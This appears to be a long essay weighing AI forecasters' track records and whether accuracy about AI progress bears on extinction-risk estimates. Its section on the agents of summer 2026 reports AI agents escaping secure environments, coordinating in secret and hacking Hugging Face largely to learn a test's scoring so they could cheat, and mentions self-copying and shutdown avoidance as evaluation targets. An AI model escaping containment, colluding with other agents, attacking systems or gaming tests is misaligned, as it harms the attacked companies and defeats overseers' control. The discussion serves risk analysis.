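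### Eighteen months of fast progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, even though superforecasters have very accurate records from forecasting tournaments on mostly short-run questions. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

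Todd was also scoring his own forecasts. In August 2025 he had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Some questions were about AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Another was about the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI.

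| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
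| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two sets of test problems were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He blames two mistakes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he underestimated how quickly scores climb. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the same amount of progress takes a model from 10% to 20%, but he had been thinking of something more like 12%.

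Todd has an interest in finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. But he reports his own misses and says that one of his forecasts, $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high. He also credits most forecasters with correctly expecting no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

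"Almost everyone" may be too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a separate survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same group's forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, and somewhat too high on a test of fixing real software bugs. Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's for 2026, so some people did see the fast progress coming.

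Superforecasters have also changed their minds more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 that asked when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did. A reader who used Todd's ranking to prefer experts over superforecasters because experts expect faster progress would by then have been wrong about which group expected it.

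### The researchers and the Riemann hypothesis

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences predicted when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, settled another of the seven on 20 November: the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open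 problem in mathematics. A computer has checked the proof.

Alpöge's guidance of the work doesn't justify the researchers' median of 2054, since few of them can have meant that AI would need 28 more years to get from this to working alone. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. That human role does matter for forecasts with strict wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so it may stay open for years. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, which was much closer than the researchers' median despite the harder test.

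Vaguer wording can make a forecast hard to judge too. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January forecast that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI produced dozens of new theorems, the writer assumed the forecast had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

The LEAP experts' forecasts were less inaccurate than the surveyed researchers'. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If that expert thought each year equally likely to bring the first success, the chance by the end of 2027 was about 12%. Todd gave such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". So Todd, who had beaten most of the panel on test scores, probably did no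 better than its median expert on the most dramatic result of the period, though the panel's question was a little easier to satisfy.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Inexperience at forecasting may explain why the researchers were so far off. Publishing at a top conference shows that someone knows part of the subject well, but it doesn't require them to have ever made a forecast. Someone who spends two years making image recognition 1% better may also come to expect progress to be that slow everywhere. A newcomer in 2024 who thought it safest to follow the profession would have been badly misled about mathematics.

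### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky as an adviser in 2022. In April 2025 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. It includes many dated numbers, so others can check his expectations.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, an assessment of a scenario they co-wrote. They estimated a "pace of progress" for each numerical prediction. If the scenario has AI reaching some level after 12 months and AI actually takes 16, the pace is 12/16, or 75%. They put the overall pace at about 65% and thought that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

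The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across the categories, which gave 58–66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise dominate the result, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

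Some individual results were far from the average. In the scenario, AI's score on a test of fixing software bugs rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model actually scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion a year. The scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic, according to Todd, was earning around $65 billion.

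In July 2026 the authors raised the overall pace to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Part of the increase came from new data, but the authors also dropped some old predictions from the count, including the ones about test scores in mid-2025. Dropping them makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it is a poor way to judge the forecasters, because their failed predictions should still count. The August update also acknowledges that the scenario's section on mid-2026, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, looks more like a miss.

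A reader also has to decide whether to judge the scenario or its authors' own forecasts. The scenario follows the course of events they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. It has AI outperforming the best human coders in March 2027, while Lifland's own median for this was 2030. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, his median for AI as good as the top experts at nearly everything then moved from about 2031 to 2035 over the rest of 2025. Deferring to the scenario would therefore have meant planning for quite a different future than deferring to Lifland. So far, the scenario has been closer on revenue than a slower forecast would have been.

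### A sceptic and some futurists

If the experts underestimated the pace of AI progress, the most dismissive critics presumably did worse, but few of them have made predictions that anyone can score. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. In 2018 he put dates on predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050 (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*).

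Ed Zitron, a technology writer, is more typical. The programmer Dan Luu checked his predictions in 2026 because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* starts with a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and claimed that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Google's parent company grew 15% in 2025 and Microsoft 17%, and profits rose at all three.

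Luu admits that a company could be dying without having died yet, a common problem in judging claims that have no date, so he also checked Zitron's reasoning. Zitron had relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, while Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. And even if Google's search engine was getting worse, Google could still have grown through YouTube and its cloud business. Luu sensibly points out that a forecaster can reason well and be wrong through bad luck, or be right every time for bad reasons, and he thinks Zitron's reasons were bad. This is decent evidence against trusting Zitron on technology companies, but it is much weaker evidence about sceptics who doubt that AI will soon match human researchers, because his claim was about the companies' finances.

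In 2022 Luu did a much larger study of people who predict the future for a living. He used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing the targets himself, and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Several others were too vague to score. Luu then looked for better forecasters, but had to pick them from memory, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison. The software engineer Steve Yegge got 50% right, and Bryan Caplan, the economist who has a doomsday bet with Yudkowsky, got 100%.

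Caplan's perfect score came mostly from making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. It illustrates Ngo's complaint about cautious people. A newcomer who ranked advisers by score would have followed someone whose method could hardly have identified AI risk in 2005.

Luu found that the good forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their errors, while the bad ones tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject and never seriously examined their old mistakes. This supports Garfinkel's complaint that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly reconsidered his forecasts of extinction after his nanotechnology forecast failed. But Yudkowsky does know his subject deeply, which Luu found to be a trait of good forecasters.

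Kurzweil's record also shows how much a score depends on the scorer. His admirers credited him with 86% accuracy, but Luu scored the list they cited at 7%. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a separate review, called him an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. It argued that even 30% would be well above chance, because the predictions weren't answers to yes-or-no questions.

### True by the date, or how late?

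Company leaders rank near the top of Todd's comparison and near the bottom of another, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running scorecard of prominent claims about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five claims, and only one had come true. The misses included forecasts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The scorecard grades whether something happened by the stated date, while Todd looks at how late it was. He found that readers would have done pretty well to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen months.

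At an event in March 2025, Amodei said that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90% of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. That week Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported the first forecast as 90% of all the code produced, and a photo caption left out "may" and "essentially" from the second, so that it read as a prediction that AI would be writing all code in a year.

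On the broad reading, Amodei was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared the claim with an estimate from Microsoft's chief executive that software wrote perhaps 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories. In October 2025, according to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, Amodei maintained that the 90% figure was now true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, a much narrower claim than the one he had made in March. Fortune (2026) reported that by late January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool was putting the company's share at "pretty much 100%".

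By its own staff's account, the first part of Amodei's prediction came true at Anthropic about a month late and the second part slightly early. The blogger John Gruber had marked the claim in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he concluded that Amodei had mainly been too glib.

The scorecard seems somewhat unfair to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The scorecard counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but his forecast was about how well AI would read scans, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure.

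The scorecard's one hit is Yudkowsky's prediction of the olympiad gold that he and Christiano had bet on, but he gave it only a 16% chance. His squared error was 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano's 8%, and both would have done much better by saying 50%.

Asking only whether something happened by the stated date also favors people who expect slow progress. Suppose an event happens in 2028, and one forecaster had said "by 2027" and another "by 2050". The first gets no credit despite being only one year off, while the second gets full credit despite being 22 years off. Under this rule, the researchers who said 2054 have a perfect record, because AI has already solved a famous problem.

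| Forecast | True by the stated date? | How far out was the timing? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within six months | No, across the industry | About a month late at Anthropic, later elsewhere |
| AI researchers: a famous mathematics problem by about 2054 | Yes | About 28 years too slow |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 | Yes | About five months too slow |
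| AI 2027 | No, on average | Progress took 1.1 to 1.4 times as long |

Someone deciding whom to defer to should mostly care about the last column. If the events an adviser predicts reliably take twice as long as the adviser says, a reader can double the predicted time. Knowing only that the predictions were wrong wouldn't tell the reader how to adjust them.

Scoring by delay has problems too. A forecast can't get a final score until the event happens, so Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 has none. Leaving out such cases will make people who expected fast progress look more accurate than they were. Looking only at someone's latest forecast can also mislead. If someone says "within a year" every January for ten years and the event comes at the end of the tenth, the last forecast looks perfect, but the ten were on average four and a half years too early.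 Company leaders have an advantage over superforecasters because they can help make their own forecasts come true, as Amodei could by telling his engineers to use Claude.

A bigger forecast from Anthropic is still open. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out why this was unlikely. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the forecast also covers biology and engineering. Multiplying the two-year forecast by Todd's factor of up to three would move the date to as late as about 2031, but nobody knows whether a correction that worked for six-month claims applies here.

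### Moving weight from one adviser to another

Yudkowsky's early predictions for nanotechnology and transhuman AI were far too soon, but the obvious alternatives to him have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. The average AI researcher's forecasts in 2024 were too slow, and so were those in Cotra's biological anchors report.

Yudkowsky published no forecasts for FrontierMath or AI revenue that could be compared with Todd's, so he shouldn't get much credit when superforecasters get those numbers wrong.

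These results also don't prove that AI researchers or superforecasters are bad forecasters in general. Most of their misses have the same cause: AI progress sped up in 2024 and kept going. Ten low forecasts therefore amount to perhaps one or two independent mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between the groups in the 2022 existential-risk tournament, where most questions weren't about AI.

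Group averages leave out the disagreement between individual experts, which accounted for about half of all the variation in forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A newcomer therefore learns fairly little about what someone will predict from knowing that they are an "AI expert", and can do better by looking for individuals who publish numerical forecasts and later report how they turned out.

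Garfinkel suggested going by the average view of smart people who have studied AI risk, and none of these comparisons measures how accurate that average has been. Kokotajlo is one member of that group with a detailed record, and his scenario has been among the most accurate on timing. But he also thinks we are "probably doomed". A newcomer who shifted weight from Yudkowsky to Kokotajlo because of their forecasting records would come down from 99% but still be far above Garfinkel's few per cent.

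## Whether accuracy about AI progress carries over to AI risk

Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. The superforecasters' record on test scores and dates is evidence that they also underestimate the risk of extinction only if both kinds of forecast depend on the same skill.

An estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction combines several judgments. Someone has to decide how likely people are to build AI far more capable than themselves, how likely that AI is to try to take control, and how likely it is to succeed and kill everyone. Here are two invented people who multiply the three together:

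| Judgment | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| People build such an AI by 2100 | 90% | 60% |
| If so, it tries to take control | 50% | 5% |
| If so, it succeeds and kills everyone | 50% | 10% |
| Extinction from AI | 22.5% | 0.3% |

Suppose AI advances much faster than the sceptic expected, and the sceptic adopts the worried person's 90%. The sceptic's estimate rises to 0.45%, which is still a fiftieth of the worried person's. Nearly all of their disagreement was about what a very capable AI would do, which test scores don't measure.

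The three judgments are partly connected, though. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, so the sceptic should probably raise the second number as well. A general fault such as overconfidence could also distort all three. A person's record on AI progress is therefore probably some evidence about their risk estimate, and one large study has tried to measure how much.

### The 2022 tournament

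Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants forecast short-run events and threats to humanity's survival. They read each other's reasoning and tried to change each other's minds, and the institute rewarded accuracy and persuasiveness.

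Hardly anyone was persuaded. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, where the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. On four measures of AI ability, the two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

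| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters much more than the experts. The experts had given the olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, close to the 8% Christiano gave it in the bet he lost to Yudkowsky.

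Multiplying the Bayes factors from all four results gives about 65 in the experts' favor. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the combined factor is probably closer to the 2 to 4 that each result gives on its own.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

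In both fields, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. This made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Perhaps the AI experts understood AI better. But experts may also tend to expect fast progress in whatever technology they study, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly.

Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard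 deviation, so combining many people's forecasts mattered much more than choosing between superforecasters and experts.

### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the less accurate ones.

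The tournament results don't show which view of long-run risk goes with better short-run accuracy. This is a problem for anyone who cites the superforecasters' 0.38% as the verdict of people with proven accuracy, and equally for anyone who answers that superforecasters missed the olympiad result and so must be wrong about extinction. Both arguments assume that short-run accuracy goes with better judgment about long-run risk.

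But the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. Even if all 169 people are included, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction. Luck also affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and this pulls the measured correlation toward zero:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounts for 30% of the variation, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14, which is within the margin of error. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.33 and would probably have stood out. The result is therefore decent evidence against a strong link between accuracy and risk estimates, but weak evidence against a small one.

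Most of the questions also had little to do with AI, so an average score would hide whether someone was better at forecasting AI than at forecasting, for example, the price of hydrogen. Scoring people only on the AI questions would not help much yet, because all four results were higher than most participants expected, and the ranking would mainly show who had expected fast progress.

The participants were an unusual group too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating these risks with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might end the world.

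People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. There would be no obvious reason for this if their AI estimates came mainly from knowledge of AI. It suggests that people partly rely on a general sense of how fragile the world is, and we can't judge whether that sense is accurate from how well they forecast an MMLU score.

### Predicting the other forecasters

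Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the institute also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, which it called "intersubjective accuracy". The participants who did best on this measure gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

The method makes some sense, because a person who can predict what informed people will conclude has probably understood their arguments. Paying for such predictions also gives participants a reason to think carefully about questions that nobody will settle in their lifetimes.

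However, it is much easier to predict a group's views if you share them. In a group whose median estimate of the risk is 1%, a participant who puts it at 1% and simply assumes that everyone else does too will predict the group well. Someone at 50% who makes the same assumption will predict it badly, whichever of them is right about AI. If the institute had recruited its participants from MIRI's offices, the pessimists would have been the better predictors. The finding may show little more than that people with low estimates were good at predicting this particular group.

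Evidence from other forecasting contests points the other way. A commenter under the announcement noted that the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out a few forecasters for strong results in his annual contests, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, the combined forecast on Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford. All three put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that someone who already thought the risk was high was more likely to notice these examples.

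### Why opponents expect the same next few years

People who are worried about AI and people who aren't largely expect the same things in the near future. The tournament participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, though they disagreed enormously about extinction. If the two groups' near-term expectations were the same, accuracy would be unrelated to risk estimates.

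Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same difficulty in 2021, because both expected existing trends to continue until AI became very powerful. A forecaster who gets a hundred questions about those trends right has shown skill, but supporters of both views can cite that record as evidence for their side.

The problem also affects the argument over whether existing methods can produce AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, using language models to draft most of the text. They point out that people who think bigger models will be enough and people who expect a plateau both predict rising benchmark scores. The two sides disagree about whether the improvement will extend to genuinely unfamiliar tasks, which is harder to test.

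The Forecasting Research Institute later looked for nearer-term events on which the two sides did differ. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports an adversarial collaboration among 22 participants, a study in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

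The participants searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would somewhat reassure the concerned group. Yet the participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

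It is easy to see why one event moves people so little. Suppose a worried person at 20% already thinks there is a 90% chance that an evaluator will report this ability. If the report would raise their estimate to 21%, its absence has to lower it to 11%, because the two possibilities must average out to what they believe now:

0.9 × 21% + 0.1 × 11% = 20%

The more likely outcome barely affects them because they have already allowed for it. The sceptics start from 0.12%, so multiplying their estimate by five would raise it to only 0.6%.

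The two groups were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do serious harm and how severe that harm could be. Forecasts of AI progress help with the question of timing but not much with severity.

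### The agents of summer 2026

Predictions about how AI behaves ought to be more relevant to extinction than predictions about what it can do. Two people may agree that an AI will be able to break into a company's computers, but disagree about whether it will ever do so unasked.

In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*. In the best-documented case, in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra, whose biological anchors report Yudkowsky had criticized, was one of the outside investigators. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the attackers were trying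 to learn how a test was scored so that they could cheat on it better.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked its anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a review of events since then, much of which was about the agents. In their account, AI systems first automated programming tasks that take hours, then started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and were attacking other companies by July. They complain that OpenAI admitted only part of this at the end of July, and that the facts turned out to be much worse than its first statements implied. The day before the review appeared, Soares (2026) had urged the public in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* to heed the warning signs at once.

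The book's main claim was that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI, a prediction that AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes as the book's one "easy call". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement that Yudkowsky and Soares also signed, likewise argues that superintelligent AI would very probably pursue goals, and the wrong ones. The July agents weren't superintelligent, so the incident doesn't test either claim directly. But it does show that agents can pursue a goal their makers didn't want, by means the makers had forbidden, which is one step in the argument.

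The way the July agents worked together fits an older prediction better. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people couldn't stay safe by playing AIs off against each other, because sufficiently intelligent ones would be able to act together as a single agent. He had in mind AIs that could reason about each other's code, while the July agents only left each other messages. Still, someone who had relied on separate agents to keep one another in check should have been more surprised than Yudkowsky.

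Critics had already argued that bad behavior by AI doesn't support the book's theory. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, criticized the book in November 2025 because, according to *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, it "comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom". According to a machine-written summary that McAleese posted in *Stephen McAleese's Shortform*, the company thought the misbehavior seen so far looked like human failings rather than alien drives. Parts of the July incident fit that reading quite well. Cotra describes agents pressing each other to risk their own results for the good of the group "in a very human way". But people acting together for the good of their own group have done a great deal of harm to outsiders, so the resemblance to humans is only somewhat reassuring.

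The company's charge that the doom story is unfalsifiable raises the question of whether Yudkowsky's supporters would have lowered their estimates if the summer had been quiet. They could have said instead that the agents were still too weak to rebel or clever enough to hide it. What happened this summer justifies noticeably more worry only for people who would have been noticeably reassured by a quiet one.

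The AI sceptic Gary Marcus was not persuaded, and two weeks after the investigators published their findings he wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that he didn't believe machines were trying to take over the world, or would be soon. He accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. His main objection is that he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. He thinks people who predict this underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

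Neither the July attack nor Marcus's record has much bearing on that objection, which is about human resilience. Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's optimistic forecast about AI and mathematics as fantasy and was badly wrong. That is a good reason to discount his next forecast about AI and mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about whether some people would survive a war with machines. Anyone who thinks it unfair to judge Yudkowsky's view of extinction by his predicted dates for nanotechnology should also think it unfair to judge Marcus's view by his error about mathematics.

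### Who else expected it

Yudkowsky can't claim much credit for the parts of the July attack that his rivals expected too. According to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), the research group Epoch AI had expected leading models to be able to carry out this sort of attack, based on expert assessments and tests of hacking ability. That forecast was about ability, so someone could make it while thinking that agents would never attack anyone without being told to.

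People who believed in a gradual takeoff also expected trouble. Sarma and colleagues explain that, on this view, weaker AI will transform the world and provide warning signs before AGI arrives. A large but survivable incident, which outsiders could investigate and learn from, fits this view at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2022 a pessimist like Yudkowsky would have put the chance of a serious incident of this kind by the end of 2026 at 80%, a gradualist like Christiano at 70%, and someone who thought AI would only ever do as it was told at 10%. The incident then favors the pessimist over the gradualist by only 80/70, or about 1.14 to 1, but it favors both of them over the third person by 7 or 8 to 1. It is therefore a good reason to stop listening to people who said this couldn't happen, but it barely helps a reader choose between a 20% and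 a 99% chance of doom.

We could learn more from what happens next, because Christiano expected experiments on weaker systems to teach researchers much more about alignment than Yudkowsky expected. If companies find ways to stop agents from behaving like this, and the same methods keep working on several generations of stronger models, that would count in Christiano's favor. Yudkowsky will look better if each new model gets around the previous fix. Neither result would settle what happens with superintelligence.

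The attack shocked even people who knew the field well. Cotra lists five things she got wrong about it when she began investigating, including its scale and the agents' motives. She had worried about AI takeover for years, but she found the attack far more severe than she expected, and it felt to her more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot".

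Both reactions suggest that people who expected danger in general still couldn't predict what form it would take or how soon it would come. They also show that an AI system's behavior can move people in a way that benchmark scores seldom do.

### From one kind of question to another

Sarma and colleagues call the general problem "limited transferability". Someone may be well calibrated on whether an AI will pass 90% on a named test by a named year, but poorly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence in general. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 old predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts' forecasts and from forecasts that had already failed. They add that AI researchers know about AI but not about forecasting, while the reverse is true of superforecasters, and that nobody has evidence about which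 kind of knowledge matters more for predicting AGI.

People who forecast short-run events learn within a year or two whether they were right and can adjust, which people who forecast extinction can't do. Short-run forecasters also usually have a trend to start from. Simple forecasting rules did well in the tournament partly because many of its questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so a good score there may largely reflect a habit of assuming that things will carry on as before.

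Assuming that nothing will change doesn't help in forecasting extinction. Humanity has never died out, so a rule that assumes no change would put the risk at zero every year and be right until the year extinction happened. This gives pessimists little support, since the same is true of any invented disaster. But the rule's success on other questions is no evidence that it is right about this one.

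Very small probabilities cause further trouble. Most forecasting practice involves events with a reasonable chance of going either way, but the sceptics and the experts in these studies were often arguing about whether a risk was 0.1%, 1% or 5%. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of a long list of unrelated events and another gives 0.1%. If 1% is the true rate, the average evidence per question is

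0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

and it takes about 213 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1. If 0.1% is the true rate, it takes about 445. The tournament had 38 resolved questions, and most of them weren't about events this unlikely. So even an outstanding superforecaster has probably never had the chance to show that their 0.1% differs from their 1%.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's skill does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in percentages and in odds such as "1 in 1,000". According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, the odds version produced estimates about a million times lower. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised everyone there. The employee expected a smaller effect for experts, who had mostly thought about the subject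 already, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller would still be enormous.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute will then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold distinctive views about extinction, which should be a better test than the one it could run in 2025. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result would favor the experts by 9 to 1, more than any of the four AI results so far. But it would only test forecasts of when AGI arrives, and people who agree about that can disagree completely about what AGI will do.

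## Turning a record into a weight

After a newcomer has compared the advisers' records as fairly as possible and has a rough idea of who is more reliable, she still has to decide how much each adviser's opinion should change her own. The philosopher Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats these as separate problems. He offers no general method for rating an adviser's judgment, because weather forecasters, dentists and gossipy neighbors all need different tests. He concentrates on how to use an adviser's opinion once you have a rating.

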